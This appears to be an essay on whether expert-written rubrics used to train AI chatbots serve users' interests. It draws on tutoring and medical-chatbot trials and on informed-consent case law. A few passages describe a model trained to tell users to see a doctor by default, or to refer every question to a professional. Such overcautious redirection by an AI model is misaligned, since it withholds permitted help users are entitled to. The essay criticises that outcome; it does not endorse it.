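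The patients and physicians also disagreed about the visits. Patients with access were less satisfied, found communication less smooth and were less inclined to follow the physician's advice. Physicians thought these patients described their symptoms more clearly and were easier to talk to, though less compliant. The surveys were much smaller than the main experiment, so these findings are less certain. They are consistent with a difference in aims, since a patient may want to question a prescription while the physician mainly wants a clear history.

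A similar problem can arise without AI. The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants* describes research on legal self-help for people facing eviction in Arizona. Among tenants with corporate landlords, those who received the help were less likely to have their cases dismissed. The researchers think that these landlords often go to court to collect rent, not only to remove tenants. Perhaps contesting such a case sometimes leads to a judgment instead of a negotiation. If so, a lawyer could find all the advice correct and still not foresee its effect on tenants.

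Court procedures can also make correct advice hard to follow. In an announcement from Stanford University (2026), the law professor David Freeman Engstrom describes them as "built by lawyers for lawyers". A tenant who gets correct advice about her deposit may still fill in the wrong form.

### Tutoring and learning

Ratings are easier to compare with results in teaching, because researchers can test what students have learned. But some of the strongest praise for AI tutors comes from studies without such a test. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), 16 American law professors wrote and answered questions of the kind students ask about contract law. They then made 2,918 blind comparisons, choosing the answer they would rather give a student. They preferred the AI models' answers to other professors' 75% of the time, and marked 3.5% of the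 AI answers as likely to hinder learning, compared with 12.1% of the professors'.

The professors tended to choose longer answers and were less likely to choose ones that were easy to read or that included questions and hints for the student. These are only correlations, but they suggest that an answer can impress a professor without being the best one for a beginner. The experiment measured the professors' preferences, not the students' learning, so it can't show whether the professors passed over answers that would have taught beginners better.

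Students aren't ideal judges of what helps them learn either, since they may want to finish more than they want to understand. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a British classroom trial in which human tutors supervised Google's LearnLM model. The tutors praised its questions but often had to step in because it kept asking them after the student had lost patience. Students taught with LearnLM were 5.5 percentage points more likely to apply what they had learned to a new topic than those with human tutors alone, though the true difference could be anywhere from −1.4 to 12.4 points. Rewarding the model for keeping students patient might have trained it to stop asking questions that were helping them.

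*The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) compares the quality of two AI tutors' feedback with what students did next, using 10,235 pieces of code from an introductory programming course. How helpful students found the feedback was more closely related to whether they acted on it, and did so correctly, than to its teaching quality. This is evidence that judging a text's quality and observing how people use it can give different results, although students can find feedback helpful without learning much from it.

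Students may also value things that don't appear in a transcript. In a cybersecurity course, *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) reports that 61% of the students who made the comparison thought the AI tutor was worse than human teaching assistants at clearing up confusion. But in their written comments, the advantage they mentioned most was that the tutor was always available, and a few liked not feeling judged. An expert comparing the tutor's explanations with the assistants' would probably agree that the assistants' were better, but would miss why a student might use the AI anyway.

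Experts and users don't always disagree. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) found that AI assistance with feedback on university work did not lower students' ratings of the feedback's usefulness or experts' ratings of its quality. *StudentBench* (2026) measures learning directly by testing students before and after tutoring for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study, and reports equivalent gains from AI and human tutors.

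### Two ratings of the same conversation

In Google's trial of a chatbot that helps patients prepare for medical appointments, experts and users agreed on average but not about individual conversations. The 802 American adults in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to guide them through the preparation step by step. Both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three primary care clinicians rated 272 of the conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them, and patients answered a survey after 460 conversations.

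The clinicians rated 67.2% of the guided conversations as comprehensive throughout, compared with 50.6% of the ordinary ones. Among the patients, 73.8% felt prepared after a guided conversation, compared with 57.0% after an ordinary one. Google would have chosen the guided version based on either group's ratings. But for conversations that both groups rated, Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between any of the clinicians' ratings and any of the patients' answers.

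They conclude that clinical quality and the patient's sense of being helped are independent, which goes further than their evidence. They tested whether the correlations were stronger than 0.30, so weaker ones could exist. On some measures the clinicians gave nearly every conversation a high mark, which left little variation to compare with the patients' answers. Some patients are also harder to please than others, so their answers would differ whatever the chatbot wrote.

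The trial can't show which reason for the disagreement matters most. Patients may have missed gaps that the clinicians saw, or wanted confidence more than completeness. A follow-up survey two weeks later could have helped, but only 59 respondents had seen a clinician by then. Of these, 72% of the guided group and 69% of the others said they had raised the topics they had prepared. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show whether the clinicians' or the patients' ratings better predicted a useful appointment.

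## When a professional's judgment is evidence of a user's interests

In Google's trial, clinicians' ratings of a conversation were a poor guide to how the patient had found it. A developer with such results still has to choose whose ratings to train on, and neither the clinician's nor the patient's settle what was good for the patient. People's *interests* are what is good for them by their own informed aims, whether or not they like it at first. The tenant may prefer an answer that promises her the whole deposit, but it isn't in her interests if she then pays a court fee for a hopeless claim.

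A developer that pays specialists for rubrics is betting that their standards match users' interests. Developers rarely spell out why they should, but the reasoning is probably something like this:

1. Specialists can detect qualities in an answer that users can't.
2. A profession's standards aim at the client's good.
3. A specialist who applies those standards to a text can tell what is good for the client without meeting her.
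4. So answers that score well on specialists' rubrics serve users.

The first three statements are each true of some answers, but the conclusion is safe only where all three are true at once.

### Facts and trade-offs

Specialists have the clearest advantage on matters of fact and technique, where patients can be badly mistaken. In *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012), Albert Mulley, Chris Trimble and Glyn Elwyn cite an American study of people with stable heart disease who were having a narrowed artery opened. Nearly 90% believed the procedure would lower their risk of a heart attack, despite definitive evidence that it wouldn't. Unlike most patients, a cardiologist would catch that error in a chatbot's answer.

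A lawyer's training doesn't help her weigh a tenant's interests against each other. Suppose the tenant could sue her landlord for her $900 but also needs a reference from the same landlord next month. The lawyer can estimate the tenant's chance of winning and the cost of trying, but not how much the reference matters to this tenant. If the lawyer's rubric gives 6 points for recommending a claim and 2 for mentioning the reference, she is making a judgment about what tenants should care about, though it looks like a judgment about the law.

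A defender of expert rubrics could reply that what people want depends partly on what they know, and that specialists have watched many people learn it. Mulley and colleagues report that 40% fewer patients with benign prostate disease preferred surgery once they learned that it could cause sexual problems. In a Toronto trial, an information aid lowered the share of angina patients who preferred surgical treatment from 75% to 58%. A surgeon who knows this may predict what a new patient will want next month better than the patient can today. But more than half of the informed Toronto patients still preferred surgery, so the facts didn't lead everyone to the same choice.

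### Standards that protect the profession

Many professional rules serve clients. A tenant's lawyer, for example, has to keep the tenant's secrets and can't also act for the landlord. But some professional habits mainly protect the practitioner. In 2005, David Studdert and colleagues reported that 93% of the 824 Pennsylvania physicians they surveyed, all in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits, practised defensive medicine, such as ordering tests or referring patients mainly to avoid liability. Pennsylvania was in a malpractice insurance crisis at the time, so the share is probably lower among physicians in general.

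Some professional rules protect practitioners' income. North Carolina's dental board, made up mostly of practising dentists, told non-dentists to stop selling teeth whitening, which they offered for less than dentists did. The Federal Trade Commission found that this unlawfully restricted competition, and in 2015 the US Supreme Court refused to exempt the board from antitrust law. A dentist who sincerely shares the board's view could write a rubric criterion that deducts points from responses that mention the cheaper service.

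Other standards suit a person with a practice better than a source of information. A physician who gets a call from a stranger has good reasons to tell him to come in. She can't examine him by phone, she may be liable if she guesses wrong, and she can offer him an appointment. A chatbot can't offer one, and the user may be asking it because he can't get one. If physicians carry this habit into their rubrics, the model will learn to tell users to see a doctor by default, which is the right advice for crushing chest pain but not much help to someone with a cold.

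Not all physicians have this reflex. One of HealthBench's criteria deducted 8 points for telling a breastfeeding mother that she must always see a provider before changing her medication schedule. Professions also correct themselves, sometimes before the law requires it. By 1998, according to *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, was advising them, broadly, to explain the options and let patients decide. The UK Supreme Court made this a clear legal duty only with that judgment, 17 years later.

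But the obstetrician in that case had not followed the approach in 1999, and two medical experts defended her in court. A profession's published standard can be better than the one its members apply. An expert who writes criteria from habit will probably use the standard she applies in practice, so a developer should at least give her the published one to work from.

### Guessing what a patient wants

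Mulley and colleagues describe two women who have surgery for breast cancer. Linda never had cancer; the hospital mixed up her biopsy results. Susan, who is 78 and has heart failure, did have it. After her mastectomy, she talks to a friend who chose hormone therapy to slow her own cancer, expecting to die of something else first. Susan realises she would have preferred that. Linda's hospital immediately launches an inquiry, but nobody at Susan's notices that anything has gone wrong. Mulley and colleagues call Susan's case a *preference misdiagnosis*. Her doctor was right about the disease but wrong about what she would have wanted if she had understood her options.

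Mulley and his coauthors cite evidence that doctors often misjudge patients' priorities. Doctors believed that 71% of breast cancer patients would rate keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% did. Among patients considering chemotherapy, doctors thought 96% would rate living as long as possible as a top priority, but 59% did. Mulley had received consulting fees and royalties for decision aids, which are meant to solve this problem, so he had some interest in showing that it is large. It is hard to attribute gaps of this size to that interest, though.

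The figures compare doctors' beliefs about patients in general with what patients said, and a doctor may be more accurate about a patient she can talk to. A rubric's author never talks to the user and has to rely on her beliefs about typical users, so the figures are more worrying for rubrics than for consultations.

Even knowing someone well doesn't make their wishes easy to predict. In a 2006 review of 16 studies, David Shalowitz and colleagues found that the relatives and others who would decide for a patient predicted the patient's treatment preferences correctly 68% of the time. *Are Veterans Getting Their Preferred Depression Treatment?* compares the treatment American veterans said they wanted with what they got. The two differed on medication for 23.7% of all the patients and on psychotherapy for 21.6%. In both cases, most of the mismatched patients wanted the treatment and didn't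 receive it. The clinicians may have had medical reasons or no available therapist, so the study doesn't measure how well they understood their patients.

An expert writing a rubric doesn't always have to guess what a user values. She can reward answers that set out the options or ask what matters most to the user, and leave the decision to the user. Mulley and colleagues also recommend that doctors start from data on what people with the same illness value. A developer could give its experts such data, although hardly any existed in 2012.

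### What doctors have to tell patients

Courts have faced a similar conflict in the law of *informed consent*, which requires that patients have enough information before they agree to treatment. They have disagreed about whether doctors or patients set the standard for "enough".

In the English case *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor was not negligent if he had followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepted as proper. The House of Lords applied this test to warnings about risk in *Sidaway* (1985), with some qualifications. A surgeon was therefore usually not negligent for failing to mention a risk if enough respectable surgeons would also not have mentioned it. A rubric that rewards whatever physicians customarily tell patients applies much the same standard.

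A federal court in Washington had already rejected this approach in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). A surgeon operated on the spine of a 19-year-old FBI clerk with back pain without telling him that the operation carried about a 1% risk of paralysis. When the clerk's mother asked whether the operation was serious, the surgeon said it was no more serious than any other. After the operation and a fall from his hospital bed, the clerk lost the use of his legs, and he still needed crutches nine years later. The surgeon testified that warning patients was bad practice because it might deter them from surgery they needed.

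Judge Spottswood Robinson, who wrote the court's opinion, doubted that doctors had any real custom about what to disclose. Doctors who testified to a custom might only be stating what they would do themselves, and a physician who writes a criterion alone might do the same. He also objected that relying on custom would let doctors alone decide what patients hear. Under his test, a doctor has to disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant. Medical experts are still needed to establish how large the risk is, but not to establish whether it matters to the patient's decision.

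Robinson thought doctors could sense from training and experience how an average patient would react. The breast cancer figures suggest he was too optimistic, so a test based on a reasonable patient works better if somebody has asked patients.

The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Montgomery*. Nadine Montgomery, who was diabetic and just over five feet tall, had told her obstetrician that she was worried about her baby's size. Diabetic mothers had a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The obstetrician didn't mention this risk, because serious harm to the baby was very unlikely and because, as she put it, "then everyone would ask for a caesarean section". The obstetrician believed that caesareans weren't in mothers' interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, which deprived him of oxygen, and he has cerebral palsy.

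Kerr and Reed held that doctors must also disclose a risk if they ought to realise that this particular patient would consider it significant, even if most people wouldn't. They took this from an Australian case about a woman already blind in one eye, for whom a risk to the other eye was especially serious. A rubric can similarly reward answers that take account of what the user has said about herself.

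They also noted that the professional test could excuse differences between doctors that came from their differing respect for patients rather than from medical science. They thought it unreasonable to make disclosure depend on the patient's questions, since the patients who know least are the least able to ask. But they didn't want doctors to bombard patients with technical information. A rubric with 40 criteria that each reward another fact would encourage a model to do the same to users.

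Kerr and Reed considered several objections to the patient-based test. Some patients would rather trust their doctor than hear about every risk, consultations are short, and doctors might practise more defensively. They replied that a patient can decline the information, and that the law should make even hurried doctors stop and have the discussion. Time is less of a problem for a chatbot, because it can give a short answer and expand on it if the user asks.

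Professional opinion still has a place in the British rule. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a doctor need only discuss the alternative treatments she considers reasonable, provided a responsible body of medical opinion supports her view. Many American states also keep a professional standard for disclosure. In these cases, courts decide when a doctor owes damages, which is a lower standard than giving the best possible answer. Still, the cases offer a sensible division of work for rubrics, in which experts establish the options and risks and the people affected decide how much each one matters.

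### Norms for an assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives a different reason to train on standards. It rejects the common view that an AI system should aim to satisfy people's preferences. Preferences change over time and across contexts, people can adapt them to oppressive or addictive circumstances, and someone may want to harm others. People form preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences are evidence of those values but shouldn't be the target themselves.

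They propose that an AI system follow norms suited to its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those norms. In their view, RLHF already relies on norms more than its usual description suggests. A labeler who picks the better of two answers is usually making what they call a *goodness-of-a-kind* judgment, for example about how well an answer follows instructions, rather than reporting what she wants for herself.

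Experts' knowledge of how a good adviser behaves justifies using their rubrics better than the idea that they know what users want. A lawyer can have that knowledge without being able to predict a tenant's wishes. But a general-purpose chatbot isn't the tenant's lawyer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant admits uncertainty about a user's preferences, leaves hard choices to the user, respects the user's values and avoids harming others. For more specialised systems, *Positive Alignment* (2026) would hold an AI tutor to the professional ethics of teaching and an AI mediator to standards of fair procedure.

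When lawyers write a rubric by themselves, their criteria may suit the role, but tenants and landlords haven't agreed to them, and this proposal requires both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the parties might never agree. They reply that a developer could use norms that people would hypothetically accept, and that people can agree on principles more easily than on a ranking of every outcome. Relying on hypothetical agreement is risky for rubrics because the developer or its experts will probably decide what tenants would accept.

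Other papers raise further difficulties, though mostly not in direct reply. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) points out that social norms can exclude or harm people, so describing a norm isn't the same as endorsing it. The Chicago physicians' habit in 1961 of hiding cancer diagnoses is an example. The paper supports a universal minimum, with local norms and personal adjustments within it. *Position* (2026), which also rejects matching preferences, says the minimum should reflect what people aspire to rather than the values they happen to hold.

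Norms also change after a developer has collected its data. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that the judgments used in training don't update by themselves. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), AI systems may even change the norms that people use to judge them. For instance, if chatbots refer every question to a professional, users may come to see any direct answer as reckless, and the next set of ratings would then seem to confirm that the chatbots were right. Both problems are good reasons to revise rubrics and to keep asking people outside the profession, but they apply to training on preferences at least as much.

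### A request for survival odds

Suppose a woman with advanced cancer tells a chatbot her cancer type and treatment, and asks for plain odds of how long she will live. Half of the people in her situation live longer than a year, and one in eight live longer than three years.

The Supreme Court of California considered a related case in *Arato v. Avedon* (1993). Miklos Arato had surgery for pancreatic cancer and ticked a box on a form at his oncologists' office to say he wanted the truth about his condition. His doctors testified that they told him most people with the disease die of it. They didn't tell him the five-year survival rate, which was 5–10% according to his family's lawsuit. His chief oncologist believed that such patients "wanted to be told the truth, but did not want a cold shower". Arato had chemotherapy and radiation and died about a year after the operation. His family argued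 that he would have refused the treatment if he had known the odds.

Medical experts disagreed about what their profession required. Two experts for the doctors testified that the standard was to give specific life expectancy figures only if the patient asked directly. The family's expert testified that a patient in Arato's position should have received them. The jury sided with the doctors, and the court upheld the verdict in an opinion by Justice Armand Arabian. The doctors said that in more than 70 visits, Arato had never asked how long he had to live. The woman has asked, so even the standard the doctors' experts described allows a direct answer.

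It's hard to predict which answer crowd workers would choose in a comparison. Some would respect her request, while others might prefer a longer and kinder reply. Most would also be imagining an illness they don't have, and Mulley and colleagues doubt the value of hypothetical preferences. The woman's own choice would be better evidence, but just after reading the answers she might choose the one that hurts least and later wish she had known the odds.

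A rubric's effect depends on who writes it. Suppose the model produces three answers to a cancer patient's question about survival. The gentle answer acknowledges her distress, explains that survival depends on many things, and suggests asking her oncologist. The plain answer opens with both survival figures, then explains which patients they come from and why her own chances could differ. The thorough answer contains everything in the other two but starts with the gentle material and puts the figures last.

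A cautious physician might give 8 points for explaining what survival depends on, 6 for suggesting the oncologist and 5 for acknowledging distress, and deduct 8 for giving figures without seeing her records. A physician who writes with patients might give 10 points for putting the odds first, 6 for giving a range and 5 for explaining where the figures come from, and deduct 7 for opening with reassurance or a referral.

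| Answer | Cautious physician's rubric (maximum 19) | Rubric written with patients (maximum 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 19 | −7 |
| Plain | 0 | 21 |
| Thorough | 11 | 4 |

The conflict is unusually stark in these invented rubrics, but they also show why small corrections may not be enough. If the cautious physician removed her penalty because the woman had asked directly, the thorough answer would rise to 19 and tie with the gentle one, while the plain answer would get only 8. The model would still gain nothing by telling the woman the odds, because the rubric gives no points for answering her question.

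The rubric written with patients has a different gap, because it would give 21 points to a plainly worded answer with the wrong figures, such as the odds for a cancer that hasn't spread. Patients can explain how they want to hear the odds, but a physician has to check the odds and add a large penalty for wrong ones.

The criterion about a range needs both a statistician's knowledge of why a median alone is misleading and a patient's knowledge of what it is like to hear only that number. When the biologist Stephen Jay Gould learned in 1982 that he had mesothelioma, a rare cancer, the literature gave a median survival of eight months. He worked out that half of patients lived longer than that, some much longer, and he lived for another 20 years.

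*Arato* also shows how a professional role can exclude some of a person's interests. The family argued that Arato needed the statistics to put his business in order before he died. Arabian rejected this because a physician is not a patient's financial adviser, which is a reasonable limit on a doctor's liability. But the woman may want the odds to decide when to stop working, and a general-purpose assistant has no reason to treat that as outside its role.

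Knowing the odds might not have changed Arato's decisions. During his treatment he read a newspaper article that gave even worse survival figures, but he continued the treatment and apparently left his business affairs as they were. His wife testified that one of his oncologists had told him the figures didn't apply to his case, which the oncologist denied. But an answer can serve someone's interests by letting them make an informed choice, even if they choose as they would have anyway.

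### How developers could improve the rubrics

Developers could start by separating factual criteria from value judgments, as Robinson did for evidence in court. Physicians would write and check the factual criteria, and people in the user's position would help set the other criteria and their weights. This takes little effort when a criterion is clearly factual or clearly a value judgment, but many are mixed. "Recommends the safest treatment" depends on medical facts but also assumes that the user values safety above everything else. The developer could replace it with one criterion that requires accurate risks for each treatment and another that requires the answer to leave the choice to the user.

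Sorting the criteria would itself involve judgment. Language models classified most of HealthBench's consensus criteria as value judgments. If that classification is right, separating these criteria from the rest would take much of the rubric out of physicians' sole control, which may be one reason for developers to hesitate.

A rubric could also reward questions about the user's aims. If a man asks about prostate surgery, the model may need to ask how much he would mind sexual side effects, because his answer could change the advice. The woman with cancer has already stated her aim, so asking her again would only delay the answer. If every question earned points, a model would probably learn to add one to every reply. The physician could instead give credit only for questions whose answers would affect the advice, and the developer could continue the conversation to check whether the model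 uses the user's answers.

Users can help write rubrics, as long as the developer chooses them carefully. Mulley and colleagues insist that data on patients' priorities must come from people who are actually sick. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing raters whom a potential harm would affect most directly, partly because they tend to know more about it. For the deposit question, that means tenants who have tried to get a deposit back. These tenants would need accurate information before setting weights, or misconceptions like the heart patients' could end up in the rubric.

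Patient co-authors may not be typical, since the sickest patients are often unable to take part. They will also disagree. Some people with advanced cancer don't want to hear any numbers, so a rubric shouldn't require survival odds in every answer about cancer. It could require the odds when the user asks for them and otherwise reward an offer to discuss them.

Outcomes are the hardest to check, but they can reveal errors that experts and users both miss. Because preference misdiagnosis usually goes unnoticed, a developer can't rely on complaints to find it. The developer could ask users who agree to a follow-up whether they understood their options and whether their decision matched what they had said mattered most. Regret is a less reliable measure, since a good decision can turn out badly. Few people may reply, as in Google's trial, and a company that contacts dying users needs to be very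 careful about consent and privacy.

These follow-ups would probably produce too little data to train a model directly, but they could be enough to test a rubric. If high-scoring answers are no better than low-scoring ones at helping people understand their options or make decisions that fit their aims, the developer has good reason to rewrite the criteria, even if every physician approves of them.
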